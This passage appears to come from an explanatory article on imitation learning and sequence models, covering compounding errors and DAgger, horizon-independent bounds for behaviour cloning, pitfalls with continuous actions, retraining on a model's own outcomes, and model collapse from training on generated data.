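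The proof would fail if a signal told the agent in advance that it would have to answer, because a hypothesis could then fit every answer shown and prescribe something different whenever the signal appeared. The agent's own answers don't count as evidence, so the hypothesis could be ruled out only if the world's replies depended on those answers. Requiring that there be no such signal is demanding, because real programs can often tell when it is their turn to act. The theorem also assumes that the true world's next output depends only on the visible history. It therefore covers an expert who follows an unknown rule, but not one who gets new private information in every round, as in the prize-or-frog problem.

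### Small errors that grow

Even a predictor that has all the expert's information will make mistakes. A program that learned to steer from recordings of a good driver was trained mostly on examples of a car in the middle of its lane. If the car drifts towards the edge, it enters a situation missing from the recordings, where the program may steer badly and make the car drift further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast the cost can grow. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations that the expert brings about, and that a bad step costs 1. The chance that its first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. After that, every remaining step may be bad too. Over T steps, the expected cost is therefore at most

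ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of T. With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, the program would make 0.1 mistakes on average in the expert's situations, but up to about 5 in its own. Over 200 steps, the figures are 0.2 and about 20.

An example from Kääriäinen (2006) comes close to the worst case. A program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time when it is given the correct previous item, it makes about 4.7 mistakes in 100 items when it is given its own previous output instead.

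Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects data from the situations that the program itself brings about:

1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy, and ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached.
3. Add these answers to the data, retrain on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε be the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected. After enough rounds, the total cost of at least one of the policies exceeds the expert's by at most *u*Tε plus a constant. If a driver can correct any bad turn of the wheel with at most 3 added to the total cost, *u*Tε is 0.3 for 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%. But if one mistake can put the car in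 a ditch for the rest of the journey, *u* may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

The proof uses ordinary regret. In each round, the loss is the current policy's error in the situations it has just created. If regret is low and some single policy imitates the expert well on all the data, at least one of the policies from these rounds must do well in the situations it creates. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, where it outperformed earlier methods.

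Asking an expert about the learner's own situations also removes self-delusion, if the expert knows the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues call this "counterfactual teaching", because training penalises the program for giving a low probability to the action the expert would have taken, regardless of what the program itself did. But self-delusion is different from the fault that DAgger corrects. DAgger would not help a program that already predicted the expert perfectly in every situation, whereas in the prize-or-frog problem the delusion persists even with a perfect model and unlimited recordings. How to remove it using recordings alone was an open problem in 2021. Once the program departs from a recording, that recording no longer shows what would have happened next, and another recording that contains the program's action may come from a case with a different hidden fact.

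### When longer tasks don't cost more

The standard account, that behaviour cloning inevitably pays a quadratic price, turned out to be too pessimistic. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the length of the task can drop out entirely when the program trains on log loss, as language models do. Their simplest result assumes that the expert's policy is deterministic and is one of N candidates. With *n* recordings and a total reward between 0 and R, the program earns less than the expert by at most

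8R ln(2N/δ) / *n*

with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recordings and 95% confidence, this is about 8.5% of R, whether the task has a hundred steps or a hundred thousand.

The proof uses the probability that the program and the expert would choose different actions at least once in a whole run, instead of the probability that they differ at a single step. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because both runs are identical until the first disagreement. The recordings therefore show how often the program would disagree with the expert when running on its own. The program does worse than the expert only in runs with a disagreement, and by at most R.

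This is consistent with the earlier theorem. The quadratic growth arises when errors at a rate of ε fall in different runs, so that up to a fraction εT of the runs contain one. With log loss, the guaranteed upper bound on that fraction depends on the number of recordings, not their length.

The result needs several conditions:

- If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the shortfall can grow in proportion to T. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this for every set of candidate policies, even if it can consult the expert while learning.
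- The program must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it learns a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates grows exponentially with T and the quadratic cost can return. Online help from the expert is then useful.
- If the expert acts partly at random and each step can earn up to 1, the program may need a number of recordings proportional to T² to do well.

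In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks made no difference or helped slightly. Results for generated text were broadly similar but less clear.

The problem must also be realizable, meaning that the program can represent the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that can't. It measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. If the best available model has an error of 0.0001 on sequences of 1,000 words, training on log loss may select one with an error of about 0.1, ignoring constants. In the worst case, any method that adds up a separate loss for each word multiplies the error by a factor proportional to the length. Another method avoids this growth in principle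 but is impractical to compute. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can avoid the growth altogether, even for a simple class of models.

Continuous actions cause a further difficulty, because a program that sets a steering angle will almost never match the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small errors can then grow exponentially, even if disturbances die out both when the expert steers and when nobody does. An error that grows by 10% per step becomes almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Their construction has two possible systems, each with its own expert whose steering would destabilise the other system. The recordings don't show which system is the real one, so a smooth, deterministic imitator can't copy the expert well and also be safe in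 both. In a simulation of such a system, random steering or none at all eventually did better than every trained imitator.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops two remedies. The first is for the program to commit to several actions at a time without looking at the results in between. Programs did better when they committed to four or eight actions, because disturbances die out by themselves in this system and it helps to react less often to one's own errors. The second is to record the expert in a wider range of situations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning works if that range is wide enough.

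### Retraining on what happened

A program can also learn from its own attempts without an expert if it receives their outcomes. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. Ten have the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five vary. The recorded experts always know the full code, so the model learns that the lock opens once a player has finished setting the switches. It can learn the ten fixed settings but has to guess the other five.

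After the first training, the model's predictions of whether the lock would open had a KL divergence of 1.39 nats from the truth. Douglas and colleagues then let the model play, labelled its failed attempts as failures, and trained it on the results. The divergence fell to 0.18 nats, but the share of games in which the model found the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining corrected the model's false confidence but didn't give it the experts' knowledge. The recordings still helped, since a model trained without them succeeded in only 0.05% of games.

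Douglas and colleagues also identify a related fault, in which the model is wrong about its own future choices. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and everything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. So when the model imitates a winner, it starts with a diamond only a third of the time, although it would follow a diamond with two more and win.

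Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this. The model now always wins after a diamond and half the time after a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that retraining converges to an optimal policy in any finite game of this kind, as long as the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

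They also trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and had it play a random opponent by imitating winners. With a draw counted as half a win, the model's average score when it went first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. However, their measure of the fault didn't fall consistently, and the theory guarantees that it will fall only in the limit. Douglas and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism helps explain why language models become better assistants when trained further on their own outputs, but they tested only toy games.

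### Training on generated data

Model-written text published online can end up in the training data of later models, usually without any record of whether it was right. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model retrained on its own text will only confirm its biases. That text may contain no new information about the world, unlike data on how people react to a model's forecasts.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that information disappears even if each model copies its training data perfectly. Suppose each generation learns from 100 sentences written by the one before. A phrase that appears in 1% of sentences has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample, and once it is absent it can't come back. Rare phrases tend to disappear first, and eventually only one sentence is left. This happens by chance alone, since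 a phrase's expected share stays the same in every generation. Shumailov and colleagues also prove that if a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to a fixed-size sample from the previous curve, its variance shrinks to zero.

They also trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text. Its perplexity was 34, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely words. When each later generation trained only on the previous one's output, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of the original data stayed in the training set, performance degraded only slightly. Their text-generation method favours likely continuations, which probably sped up the narrowing of the models' output.

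Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the internet doesn't replace the old. They trained small language models on children's stories. The error on real stories rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the earlier data, including the original stories. Models of molecules gave similar results. For models trained on images of faces, adding to the earlier data only slowed the decline in quality, and details such as glasses disappeared.

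A simple linear model explains most of this. The table gives the total error as a multiple of the first generation's error, except in the last row, which gives an upper limit on that multiple.

| Training data in generation *i* | Error added in generation *i* | Total after 10 | Total after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest output only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| The latest output only, but *i* times as much | 1/*i* | 2.9 | 5.2 |
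| All data so far, including the real data | 1/*i*² | 1.55 | 1.63 |

In the last case the total never exceeds 1.65, although the real data become a smaller and smaller share of the whole.

Later work has mostly confirmed the contrast but found more limits on when real data prevents collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable when training uses no real data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that even accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. A fixed share of real data is not always enough either. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model that got 10% fresh real data in each generation drifted steadily away from the true distribution, and its outputs became more spread out instead of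 narrower. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a small proportion of generated data does serious harm in some settings, while careful use of generated data helps in others.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theory counts only error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter test, comparing a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating generated data can leave a model worse than one trained on the real data alone, even though its error stays bounded. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which as little as 0.1% of generated data can stop a model from improving further. This is a serious loss for a developer who expects more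 data to help, but each generation isn't necessarily worse than the last.

The remedies resemble those for a single agent. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports that checking generated data well enough before training on them can reduce the damage, just as the padlock model improved its predictions once it learned which attempts had failed. Developers can also try to identify generated text and leave it out. This applies the intervention rule to a whole dataset, because it gives the model's own outputs no weight as evidence. But much generated text online is now hard to tell from human writing. Even if a developer could recognise everything its own models had written, it would still have to deal with text from other companies' models, some of which learned from its models' outputs.
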